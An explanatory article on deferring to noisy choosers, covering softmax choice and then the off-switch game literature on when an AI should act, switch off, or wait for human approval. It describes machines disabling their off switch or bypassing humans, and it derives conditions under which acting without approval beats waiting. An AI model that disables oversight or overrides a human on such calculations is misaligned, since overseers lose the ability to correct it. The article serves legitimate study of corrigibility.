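# Deferring and abstaining when choices are noisy

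## What random choice does to expected payoffs

In decision theory, a noisy chooser is an agent whose choices are partly random, usually with better options more likely than worse ones. The agent may be a person, a committee or a machine. Because it sometimes takes a worse option when a better one is available, anyone who depends on its choices has reason to question whether it should choose at all. Economists, psychologists, computer scientists and political theorists have studied two alternatives. Deferring means letting another chooser, or oneself at a later time, make the choice and accepting the result. Abstaining means taking a "no choice" option that has its own payoff, as when a voter stays at home or a shopper leaves without buying. An agent can also ask for another's choice or opinion and still make the decision itself, which is neither deferring nor abstaining.

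Deferring is usually compared with the best fixed option, which is the single option with the highest expected value given what is known before the choice, taken with probability 1. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus that of the best fixed option, so a positive Δ favours handing the choice over. A chooser's knowledge can make Δ positive, but randomness alone cannot, except in games against an opponent who adapts and in a few special cases such as limited memory.

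### Noisy choice and the softmax rule

Experimental subjects offered exactly the same alternatives twice, sometimes only a few minutes apart, do not always make the same choice. Woodford (2014), in *An Optimizing Neuroeconomic Model of Discrete Choice*, traces the experimental evidence for this noisy choice back to Mosteller and Nogee in 1951. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, call such inconsistency ubiquitous in economic decisions.

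The most widely used formula for it is the softmax rule, which economists call logit. If option i has value uᵢ, a softmax chooser picks it with probability

πᵢ = exp(uᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/β).

β is the noise level. As β falls towards 0, the chooser stops making errors, and as β grows large, the choice approaches a uniform lottery over the options. With two options, the formula depends on their values only through the gap d between them, so the chooser picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/β)).

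The rule has two classic derivations. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from a condition on choice probabilities called the choice axiom. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) restates the axiom for an option a in a set B that is part of a larger set A. The probability of choosing a from A must equal the probability that the choice from A lands in B, times the probability of choosing a from B. Equivalently, the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Luce proved that if each option has some chance of being chosen over any other when only those two are offered, the axiom holds exactly when each option a has a number α(a) such that its choice probability is proportional to exp(α(a)). Setting α equal to u/β gives softmax.

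The other derivation uses the random utility model, which goes back to Thurstone in 1927 and entered economics through McFadden in the 1970s. The chooser gives each option the score uᵢ + β·εᵢ, where the εᵢ are independent random terms, and takes the option with the highest score. If the terms follow the type I extreme value distribution, which is bell-like with a long right tail, the choice probabilities are again softmax.

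What the random term stands for matters a good deal. It may be an error in judging an option whose true value is uᵢ. It may also be a real and passing change in taste, so that the option is truly worth uᵢ + β·εᵢ on that occasion. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, points out that both readings predict the same choices from a single menu and come apart only when one asks how much the menu as a whole is worth. If the noise is error, the menu is worth the average of the true values, weighted by the choice probabilities:

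softmax average = Σᵢ πᵢuᵢ.

If the noise reflects variation in the chooser's tastes, the chooser actually receives the highest score each time, so the menu is worth the expected maximum score. For softmax, this gives a different formula, the log-sum β·ln Σ exp(uᵢ/β).

Woodford argues for the error reading. A taste that reverses within minutes hardly counts as a preference. People who judge which of two tones is louder show the same gradual curves, making more errors as the tones get closer in loudness, and a change of preference cannot explain those errors. People also repeat their slower choices less consistently, which makes sense if the mind works from a noisy picture of the options but is hard to explain if it sees them perfectly and only its wants change. These arguments rest on plausibility and parsimony. They seem persuasive for repeated laboratory choices, but less so for a choice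 between dishes on two evenings a month apart.

Assuming a constant β is also a simplification. Ke tested it on two classes of about 50 doctoral students each at the University of Michigan. The students first chose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. They then chose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. For anyone who maximises expected utility, the difference in expected utility between the two options is the same in both pairs, so a softmax chooser with constant β should take the riskier option equally often in each. In both classes, the split differed between the pairs. Ke suggests that people may make more errors when all the options are valuable. The results below depend on a constant β only where they use softmax numbers.

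### Known values: no random choice beats the best option

Suppose first that the values u₁, …, uₙ are known and that a chooser picks option i with probability πᵢ, by softmax or by any other rule. Let u* be the highest value. Every uᵢ is at most u*, and the probabilities sum to 1, so

Σ πᵢuᵢ ≤ Σ πᵢu* = u*.

The expected payoff equals u* only if all the probability falls on options worth u*. A softmax chooser with β above 0 gives every option some probability, so its expected payoff is less than u* unless all the options are equally good.

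Suppose a noisy chooser faces two options worth 10 and 8, with β = 1. The gap is 2, so the chooser picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 88%. The softmax average is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 8, or 9.76. At β = 2 the chooser picks the better option 73% of the time and averages 9.46, and at β = 5 the figures are 60% and 9.20. A person who knows both values and wants the best result should take the option worth 10 rather than defer to the noisy chooser.

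With two options, the expected loss is the gap times the chance of an error, or d/(1 + exp(d/β)). A larger gap makes an error worse but also less likely, which limits the loss. The loss is largest when the gap is about 1.28β, where it reaches about 0.28β. In the example it is 0.24.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives the bound in a more general form. A way of valuing choices is convex if a lottery over two choices is never worth more than the average of their values, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. Under any convex valuation, no lottery over options can be worth more than the best of them. Expected utility is convex because it is linear in the probabilities. Icard's opening example is a driver at an empty crossing who would like to skip the stop sign but worries about a hidden patrol car. Once the driver has assigned a probability to the patrol car, flipping a coin between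 stopping and skipping has a lower expected value than the better of the two, unless they are exactly tied.

### What an added option does

An error-free chooser never loses from a longer menu, since it can ignore whatever is new. A noisy chooser can lose. Suppose the present options have the softmax average A, and a new option worth v joins them and attracts probability q. Softmax leaves the odds among the old options as they were, so their probabilities all shrink by the same factor, 1 − q, and the new average is

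A′ = (1 − q)·A + q·v = A + q·(v − A).

The chooser's average therefore rises if the new option's value v is greater than the present average A, and falls if v is smaller. An option that is better than the worst one on the menu can still lower the average.

Adding an option to abstain can therefore lower the average payoff. If a "no choice" option worth 9 is added to the options worth 10 and 8, the chooser picks the option worth 10 with a probability of about 67%, the option worth 8 with about 9%, and "no choice" with about 24%. The average drops from 9.76 to 9.58. Abstaining replaces some picks of the option worth 8, which is a gain, but it replaces more picks of the option worth 10. Other additions to the same menu, again at β = 1, have the following effects.

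| Value of the added option | Chance that the chooser picks it | New softmax average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 9.73 |
| 8.5 | 16% | 9.55 |
| 9 | 24% | 9.58 |
| 9.8 | 42% | 9.78 |
| 10 | 47% | 9.87 |

Adding a middling option does the most harm, because the chooser may well pick it even though it is worth less than the chooser's average payoff. An option worth 5 hardly matters because the chooser rarely picks it. The table also compares two uses of abstention. If someone else can impose the abstention, the payoff is 9.8, slightly better than when the noisy chooser picks from the original pair. If the same abstention is only added to the menu, the chooser often picks something else and the average is 9.78. Both are below the best fixed option's payoff of 10.

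For the same reason, improving an option already on the menu can lower the average. Ke compares two menus at β = 1. The first has an option worth 2 and another so bad that the chooser almost never picks it, so its average is close to 2. The second has options worth 2.1 and 1, each better than its counterpart in the first, but its average is only about 1.83. The average is lower because the second menu's options are closer in value, so the chooser picks the worse one more often.

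Ke proves that this extends beyond softmax. No way of valuing a two-option menu has all three of these properties one might want: the menu's value rises when one option improves and the other does not get worse; it lies between the values of the two options; and it approaches the value of one option as the other becomes unboundedly bad. Suppose two distinct options are both worth u, so the menu must also be worth u. If one option then gets worse without bound, the first property requires the menu's value to fall below u and keep falling, but the third requires it to return to u in the limit, which is a contradiction. Models of error such as softmax satisfy the last two properties but not the first.

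The added-option rule depends on Luce's condition that adding an option leaves the odds among the old ones unchanged. This condition has a well-known weakness, which Debreu raised in 1960, because softmax counts a duplicate as a separate option. In the example, adding a second copy of the option worth 10 raises the average from 9.76 to 9.87, although the chooser has gained nothing new. Ke acknowledges the problem but accepts the condition. With a real chooser, a new option that closely resembles an old one will probably take most of its probability from that old option, so the effect on the average depends on which option it resembles.

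### Uncertain values: what the chooser has to know

When the options' values are known, deferring to a noisy chooser is at best as good as picking the best option directly, so deferring can only be better when the values are uncertain. Suppose the party deciding whether to defer does not know the values and treats them as random quantities U₁, …, Uₙ. The chooser may know more, so its probability πᵢ of picking option i can vary with the values and is also random from the first party's point of view. For given values, the average payoff from deferring is Σ πᵢUᵢ. The expected value of deferring is therefore E[Σ πᵢUᵢ] = Σ E[πᵢUᵢ], where E is the expectation given what the first party knows.

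The covariance of two quantities is the expectation of their product minus the product of their expectations. It is positive when one tends to be high as the other is high. Replacing each E[πᵢUᵢ] by its two parts gives

E[Σ πᵢUᵢ] = Σ E[πᵢ]·E[Uᵢ] + Σ Cov(πᵢ, Uᵢ).

The first sum is a weighted average of the options' expected values, since the weights E[πᵢ] add up to 1. By the argument for known values it cannot exceed the highest expected value, max E[Uᵢ], which is what the best fixed option pays. Subtracting that maximum from both sides gives the incentive to defer:

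Δ = Σ Cov(πᵢ, Uᵢ) − ( max E[Uᵢ] − Σ E[πᵢ]·E[Uᵢ] ).

The bracket is the shortfall, which is what the first party expects to lose because the chooser does not always pick the option that looks best beforehand. The covariances are the only source of gain. Deferring beats the best fixed option only if the chooser picks an option more often when it is worth more, and the resulting gain exceeds the shortfall.

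If the picks are independent of the values, every covariance is zero. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can carry out an action worth U to a human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait while the human decides. Suppose the human lets the action go ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever U is. The expected payoff of waiting is then pU, which never exceeds the larger of U and 0. To the robot, such a human is no different from a random failure like a lightning strike. A link between the human's decision and U can give the robot a reason to wait, even if the human makes softmax errors.

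The covariances also vanish if the first party already knows every value, because a constant does not vary with anything. So the chooser must know something that the first party does not, and that knowledge must concern the differences between the options. Suppose all the values rise or fall together by an amount C that only the chooser knows. Then C contributes Σ Cov(πᵢ, C) to the sum, which equals Cov(Σ πᵢ, C) and is zero because Σ πᵢ is always 1. A forecaster who can tell a good year from a bad one, but not which investment will do better within it, is therefore of no use as a chooser. A well-informed chooser with other aims may pick options more often when they are worth less to the first party, in which case the covariances add to the loss.

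Suppose option S is worth 9 for certain, and option T is worth 11 or 5 with equal probability. T's expected value is 8, so S is the best fixed option. A softmax chooser can see which value T has. With β = 1, it chooses T 88% of the time when T is worth 11 and 2% of the time when T is worth 5. The expected payoff from deferring to it is 10.76 in the first case and 8.93 in the second, which averages 9.84. The gain over always choosing S, Δ, is therefore 0.84. The same calculation for other noise levels gives the following results.

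| Noise level β | Sum of covariances | Shortfall | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −0.02 |
| very large | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The shortfall barely changes as noise increases, and even an error-free chooser has one, because it takes T half the time and T is worth less on average. Noise lowers the expected payoff in this example by weakening the link between the chooser's picks and the options' values. Deferring stops being worthwhile at a noise level of about 4.8, even though the chooser still finds the better option in most cases, because each pick of a bad T loses 4 while each pick of a good T gains only 2.

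An abstention with a known payoff has no covariance of its own, so whoever decides about deferring can count it among the fixed options. For an informed chooser, the added-option rule applies separately to each way the values may turn out. An abstention worth less than the chooser's current average would lower that average if the values were known, but it may raise the average of a chooser that can tell when to use it. In the example at β = 1, the informed chooser averages 9.84 without an abstention and 9.92 with one worth 9.5. When T is worth 11, the abstention draws some choices away from T and lowers the expected payoff by 0.21. When T is worth 5, the abstention is the best option on the menu and raises the expected payoff by 0.35.

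### Opponents who adapt

Everything so far assumes that the options' values do not depend on how the chooser picks. This assumption fails in games, and the standard example is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the second has the opposite payoffs. Icard describes the game as a penalty kick, in which the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side. If the kicker has shot right three times in a row, the goalkeeper may expect right again. But the kicker may foresee this and shoot left, the goalkeeper may foresee that, and so on without end.

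If the first player shows heads with probability p, their expected payoff is 2p − 1 when the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2p when the opponent shows tails. An opponent who knows p, or guesses it well, will choose whichever is worse for the first player, making the first player's expected payoff −|2p − 1|. This is 0 at p = ½ and negative for any other p, falling to −1 if the first player always makes the same move. Only the even mixture therefore guarantees an expected payoff of 0 against every opponent. The weighted-average bound fails here because the value of showing heads depends on p.

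Not all noise gives this protection. A player who leans to one side 88% of the time, like the softmax chooser with a gap of 2 at β = 1, can expect to lose 0.76 a round to an opponent who has noticed. Mixing also has no advantage against an opponent who shows heads with a fixed probability r. The first player's expected payoff is then (2p − 1)(2r − 1), which is at most |2r − 1|, and the player can get that much by always showing the side that the opponent shows more often. When r is exactly ½, every strategy has an expected payoff of 0. The guarantee therefore matters to a player who fears being outguessed, but a player with a settled estimate of the opponent's play can always find a fixed move that does as well as any mixture.

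Other common arguments for acting at random, such as the need to explore, are weaker than they seem. A diner who sometimes orders an unknown dish may find a new favourite, and programs that learn by trial and error often add noise to their choices for the same reason. But once the diner has probabilities for how good the dishes are, Icard's argument applies to whole plans of what to order on each visit, so some plan without randomness does at least as well as any random one.

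Icard defends one further exception, for agents with finite memory. Suppose, for example, that an agent must press one of two buttons on each of two occasions, earns 1 only if it presses each button once, and cannot remember on the second occasion whether it has acted before. Any fixed rule makes it press the same button twice and earn 0. If it flips a coin each time, it succeeds half the time. The bound on random choice does not apply here because it covers only lotteries over the fixed rules that the agent could follow, and a new coin flip on each occasion can produce sequences that none of those rules can.

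## A machine that may wait for a fallible human

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it will rarely reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In 2015, Soares and others looked for an addition to a machine's utility function that would make it accept shutdown without changing the rest of its behaviour. At best, they could make the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

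In *The Off-Switch Game*, the machine instead tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what it is, so a human reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine's plan is bad. Leaving the switch in working order means deferring to someone whose choices are noisy. Whether deferring is worthwhile depends on how uncertain the machine is and on how often, and when, the human errs.

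### The three moves

The game has one machine, one human and one proposed action, which is worth U to the human. The machine moves first and can act, switch itself off or wait. In practice, acting means bypassing the human or disabling the switch. If the machine waits, the human either presses the off switch or lets the action go ahead. The machine and the human receive the same payoff.

| Machine's move | Payoff if the human would press | Payoff if the human would approve |
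|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U but cannot write it down for the machine, which has only a belief about U in the form of a probability distribution. The machine can be uncertain about U even if it knows exactly what the human likes, because it may not know some fact that makes the action disastrous.

The two fixed options are acting and switching off. If π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead, the incentive to wait is

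Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Suppose first that E[U] is positive, so that acting is the best fixed option. Waiting and acting lead to different results only if the human presses the switch, and therefore

Δ = −E[(1 − π(U))·U] = −Pr(press)·E[U | press].

The last factor is the action's expected value given that the human has pressed. Waiting beats acting exactly when this value is negative, which means that a press would be strong enough evidence for the machine to drop its plan. If E[U] is negative, the machine would otherwise switch off, and the same reasoning gives Δ = Pr(approval)·E[U | approval]. Waiting then beats switching off if the human's approval would be strong enough evidence to make the plan's expected value positive.

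### A human who never errs

An error-free human approves the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting then yields the greater of U and 0. Neither acting nor switching off can do better for any value of U, so Δ is never negative. Δ equals the smaller of the expected loss that the human's veto prevents, E[max(−U, 0)], and the expected gain that the human's approval secures, E[max(U, 0)]. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both amounts are positive, so waiting is strictly better than acting or switching off.

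This holds even for a machine that is nearly sure of its plan. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which a digital assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its owner. The assistant's belief about the value of the booking is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking outright has an expected value of 10. If the assistant waits, the owner approves with probability 60%, and approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18. If the belief is instead uniform between −10 and 90, the assistant is 90% sure that the owner would want the hotel, and waiting is still better, at 40.5 against 40. But Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5, and a small penalty for waiting would eliminate it.

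Neth argues that the result rests on strong assumptions, including that the machine maximises expected utility. Some other decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and a machine that follows such a rule may prefer not to learn what the human thinks. This objection has little force when the human makes no errors, because waiting then does at least as well as acting or switching off whatever the value of U, so even a very cautious machine loses nothing by waiting. It matters more when the human's verdict can mislead. Neth also notes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as expected-utility maximisation. The game shows what would be rational for a machine with certain goals and beliefs, but not whether any real system has them.

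### A machine that is certain of U

Now let the machine know that U equals some number u. If u is positive, acting pays u and waiting pays π(u)·u. If u is negative, switching off pays 0 and waiting again pays π(u)·u. The difference is

Δ = −(1 − π(u))·u if u ≥ 0,

Δ = π(u)·u if u < 0.

In both cases, Δ is −|u| times the probability that the human makes the wrong decision. It is 0 if the human never errs or if u is 0, and negative otherwise. This is the weighted-average bound for known values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same conclusion in words, but the two cases in their printed formula seem to be swapped. Read literally, the formula would give a machine that is certain of u a positive incentive to wait for a noisy human.

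Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove the result again for a machine that first learns the human's utilities from a set of noisy choices. They also ran 1,000 simulations, in which they drew a random utility function, gave a simulated machine 30 noisy comparisons between pairs of options, and computed whether it should act, switch off or wait. They tested four ways of learning from the comparisons. One kept only the most probable utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and a machine that learned this way never waited. The other three kept some measure of uncertainty, and machines using them sometimes waited. These three gave similar results, although some were much cruder approximations.

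The simulation's result for the machine with the single estimate was almost inevitable, because the formula above applies to any machine without uncertainty, however wrong its estimate is. The design risk is that a system can know very little about what people want and still have no incentive to wait, if its learning method discards the uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues also add a cost of communicating. When a machine is certain of U, waiting for a human who never errs only ties with the best fixed option, so if communicating has any positive cost, the machine will not wait even for that human.

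### Softmax errors and a normal belief

People do err, and sometimes badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is quite clear and the toddler is in no position to judge how well it is driving. To study less extreme cases, they assume that the human is a softmax chooser. With U on one side and 0 on the other, the softmax rule becomes

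π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The machine's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its density f satisfies f′(u) = −f(u)·(u − μ)/σ², and integration by parts then gives

E[(U − μ)·π(U)] = σ²·E[π′(U)],

where π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U. The expected payoff of waiting is therefore μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π′]. Subtracting the best fixed option, which pays μ or 0, leaves −μ·(1 − E[π]) + σ²·E[π′] when μ is positive and μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π′] when it is negative. A single formula covers both:

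Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(correction).

A correction is a human decision that overrules the machine's best guess. The human corrects the machine by pressing the switch if μ is positive and by approving if μ is negative.

The left side of the integration step is the covariance of π(U) with U, so the two terms are the covariance and the shortfall in the general formula for deferring. Switching off adds nothing to the covariance because its payoff is constant. For a softmax human, the slope π′ equals π(1 − π)/β, so the covariance is small when the human is very noisy. It is also small when the human is almost certain to approve or almost certain to press, since π(1 − π) is then close to 0 and the machine could have predicted the decision.

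When μ is 0, the shortfall is also 0. The machine is then indifferent between acting and switching off, and it is worth waiting for any human who is even slightly more likely to approve better actions than worse ones.

The following figures are for a belief with μ = 0.48 and σ = 1. Acting is worth 0.48.

| Noise level β | σ²·E[π′] | \|μ\|·Pr(correction) | Δ | Payoff of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
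| 0 | 0.356 | 0.151 | 0.204 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.172 | 0.111 | 0.591 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.007 | 0.487 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.213 | −0.096 | 0.384 |
| very large | 0 | 0.240 | −0.240 | 0.240 |

Noise hurts mainly through the covariance, as in the earlier example with options S and T. The shortfall rises only from 0.151 to 0.240 as the human comes to press the switch half the time.

### The exact threshold

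Δ changes sign just above β = 1 in the table, and a simple rule gives the exact point. For a softmax human and a normal belief, waiting is at least as good as the best fixed option if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

with a tie when the two sides are equal. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this by rewriting the expectation as one over a normal distribution with a shifted mean. A slightly different route makes it easier to see where the threshold comes from.

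Take μ to be positive. Waiting is then better than acting exactly when U has a negative expected value given a press. Compare an action worth u with one worth −u, where u is any positive number. Before the human has decided anything, the machine's belief favours the good action over the bad one by the ratio

f(u)/f(−u) = exp(2μu/σ²).

A softmax human is less likely to press for the good action than for the bad one, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

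(1 − π(u))/(1 − π(−u)) = exp(−u/β).

Given a press, the odds of u against −u are the product of these ratios, exp(u·(2μ/σ² − 1/β)). If 2μ/σ² is smaller than 1/β, the exponent is negative for every u, so each bad value is more probable than the good value of the same size. The expected value of U is then negative, and the machine should wait. If 2μ/σ² is larger, each good value remains more probable than its bad counterpart, so the expected value stays positive even after a press. If the two are equal, the values cancel in pairs and the machine is indifferent. The condition for waiting is therefore μ ≤ σ²/(2β).

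The case of negative μ follows by replacing U with −U. A softmax human treats gains and losses alike, with π(−u) = 1 − π(u), so this replacement swaps acting and switching off and leaves Δ unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues show that Δ is unchanged for any belief and any human whose choices satisfy this equation.

With μ = 0.48 and σ = 1, acting is worth 0.48. At β = 1 the threshold is 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.487, so waiting is better. At β = 2 the threshold is 0.25 and waiting is worth 0.384, so acting is better. The two options are equal at β = σ²/(2μ), or about 1.04. Waiting is better at β = 1 even though the human makes the wrong decision about 31% of the time, because acting would also be wrong about 32% of the time and a softmax human's errors are concentrated where they do the least harm.

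The threshold grows with the square of the machine's uncertainty, σ, so halving σ cuts the threshold to a quarter. The machine's incentive to wait can therefore disappear quickly as it learns what the human wants. A noisier human also lowers the threshold, but never to 0.

### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Few real beliefs are normal, and people's errors need not follow the softmax rule. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions. In their model the human is a rational player whose utility function is sometimes the exact opposite of the machine's. This allows a standard game-theoretic analysis, but for the machine's calculation all that matters is how often the human decides wrongly. They reduce the problem to five numbers:

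- p, the probability that U is at least 0;
- g, the average value of U when it is at least 0;
- ℓ, the average size of the loss when U is negative;
- r₊, the probability that the human decides rightly when U is at least 0;
- r₋, the probability that the human decides rightly when U is negative.

Acting is worth p·g − (1 − p)·ℓ. If the machine waits, it gets the gain only when the human correctly approves, and suffers the loss only when the human wrongly approves, so waiting is worth

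p·r₊·g − (1 − p)·(1 − r₋)·ℓ.

Subtracting the value of acting gives

(1 − p)·r₋·ℓ − p·(1 − r₊)·g.

The first part is the harm that the human prevents, and the second is the benefit that the human blocks. Waiting beats acting if the first part is larger than the second, and it beats switching off if the value of waiting is positive. The signs in the published comparison are unreliable, because the printed condition for preferring to act requires two terms that are never positive to add up to more than 0, which is impossible.

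Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the human is right with probability r in either case. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting is worth

0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 4,

which is more than 2 only if r is greater than 0.6. A human who is right 55% of the time does better than a coin, and waiting for that human is worth 1.5, which is better than switching off. But the machine can already be right 60% of the time by acting, so it should act. With equal stakes on both sides, the human has to be right more often than the machine's best guess.

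Unequal stakes change this. If the human is equally accurate in both cases and acting is the best fixed option, waiting is better when

r > p·g / (p·g + (1 − p)·ℓ).

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting has an expected value of 4, and the machine is 90% sure that the action is good, yet it should wait for any human who is right more than about 64% of the time. The loss is rare but so large that preventing it some of the time makes up for many blocked gains.

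By the same rule, the incentive to wait in the second hotel example was fragile. Neth points out that an assistant might hear its owner over a noisy line and mistake a yes for a no, or the reverse. When its belief ranges from −10 to 90, the assistant should wait only if the verdict it hears is right more than 98.8% of the time. When its belief ranges from −40 to 60, 70% accuracy is enough.

The value of waiting depends on which errors the human makes as well as how many, because one kind of error can do more harm than the other. In the ±10 example, waiting is worth 4 if the human approves every good action and stops half of the bad ones. It is worth 3 if the human stops every bad action but also half of the good ones. Waiting is better than acting in both cases. A human who approves everything is right 60% of the time, but waiting is then worth exactly as much as acting because the human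 never uses the switch.

Wängberg and colleagues present the five numbers as sufficient for every belief and every pattern of error. This claim is too strong if r₊ and r₋ are the human's rates of correct decisions. The formula multiplies each rate by an average gain or loss, which is correct only if the human is no more likely to err over small amounts than over large ones. A softmax human is much more likely to err over small amounts. For the normal belief with μ = 0.48, σ = 1 and β = 1, the rates are about 71% for good actions and 65% for bad ones. With these rates, the formula values waiting at about 0.41, but the true value is 0.487. Acting is worth 0.48, so a machine using the formula would act when it should wait.

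Weighting each decision by its stakes fixes this. Let r₊ be the share of the total expected gain that the human lets through, and r₋ the share of the total expected loss that the human stops. The comparison is then exact for any belief and any errors. So an overseer's record of right and wrong decisions can be a poor guide to whether a machine should wait. A person who lets many trivial problems pass but catches the serious ones is more useful than the record suggests, and one who does the opposite is less useful.

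### The designer's trade-off

More uncertainty strengthens a machine's incentive to wait, so a designer who wants it to leave its switch alone might make it very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine the drawbacks of doing this. In their model, a designer programs a machine for customers whose values for an action follow a normal distribution. Each customer gives the machine a noisy signal of U, which the machine combines with what the designer knows about customers in general. The designer can make the machine treat the signal as noisier than it is, which leaves the machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants.

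In their calculations, the machine's average value to the customer is highest when the spread of its belief is exactly what correct updating would produce. Widening the belief beyond that point increases Δ, the incentive the machine computes from its own belief, but lowers that average value. The true benefit of waiting depends on the correct belief, so a wrong belief does not increase it.

Part of the loss comes from unnecessary waiting. Consider a machine whose evidence supports a belief with μ = 1 and σ = 1, facing a human with β = 1. The threshold is 0.5, so the machine should act, for an expected payoff of 1. If the designer makes it believe that σ is 2, the threshold rises to 2 and the machine waits. Because the human sometimes stops good actions, the expected payoff falls to about 0.87.

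A machine that discounts its evidence also becomes worse at choosing what to propose. This hardly matters with one possible action, but with many, the machine has to pick one to show the human, and it will often pick a poor one if it has learned too little from the signal. A completely uncertain machine would have no basis for picking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the same incentive to wait comes with a larger loss of value as the number of available actions grows, and they expect oversight to become harder to secure as a system's decisions become more complex.

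Too little uncertainty can also reduce the payoff. With μ = 0.48, σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the machine should wait, for a payoff of 0.59. If it underestimates σ as 0.5, its threshold is 0.25 and it acts, for a payoff of 0.48. In this model, a machine that waits when it should have acted can expect to lose at most half of μ, because a softmax human approves more often than not when μ is positive. The loss from acting when it should have waited has no such limit and grows with the true σ. A designer who does not know the right spread therefore has some reason to err towards more uncertainty, particularly if a bad action could be very harmful.

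Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, which studies a machine that learns from a human's orders. In every round, the machine receives an order, uses it to estimate what the human wants, and then decides whether to follow it. Because the machine makes the final decision, this is closer to asking than to waiting. They prove that the best such machine never has a lower expected payoff than one that always obeys, and that it always obeys only if the human never errs. The noisier the human, the more the machine eventually gains by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly.

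These results assume that the machine has a correct model of what people might care about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that determine their value, Milli and colleagues gave the machine models with too few features or too many. A machine that lacked some of the features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A machine with irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend the more complex model when in doubt, so that the machine errs on the side of obeying.

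## When the human knows less, errs differently or oversees two machines

The threshold for waiting applies to one machine and one human, who knows exactly what the action is worth and whose errors follow the softmax rule. An overseer may instead know less than the system, make other kinds of mistakes, or oversee several systems.

### Private information on both sides

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three moves and the shared payoff but lets the machine and the human each see only part of the facts. Neither makes errors, since each does what is best given what it sees and what it knows of the other's decision rule. In the original game, the machine had no reason to bypass the switch if the human made no errors, but it can have one when each has private information.

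In their main example, a machine has code for deleting files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Person's version | Payoff of running legacy code | Payoff of running modern code |
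|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. A person on version 1.0 faces an even chance of 3 or −5 and should press the switch, while a person on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or 5 and should approve. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The two do better if the machine runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The person keeps the same rule, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75, which is higher than with any other pair of rules.

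When the code is legacy code, the person's rule blocks the payoff of 3 and lets the −1 through. Waiting is then worth −0.5 to the machine, and acting is worth 1. The earlier condition still holds if the machine also counts what it has seen itself: waiting beats acting only if the action has a negative expected value given a press. Here, given legacy code and a press, the action is worth 3. An error-free human is therefore no longer guaranteed to meet the condition, because a choice that is right given what the human knows can be reliably wrong given what the machine knows.

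The guarantee holds again if the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber and colleagues prove that some best joint plan then has the machine always wait, even if neither side knows all the facts. If the machine knows everything relevant that the human knows, some best joint plan has it never wait. Between these extremes, waiting does not increase steadily as the human learns more.

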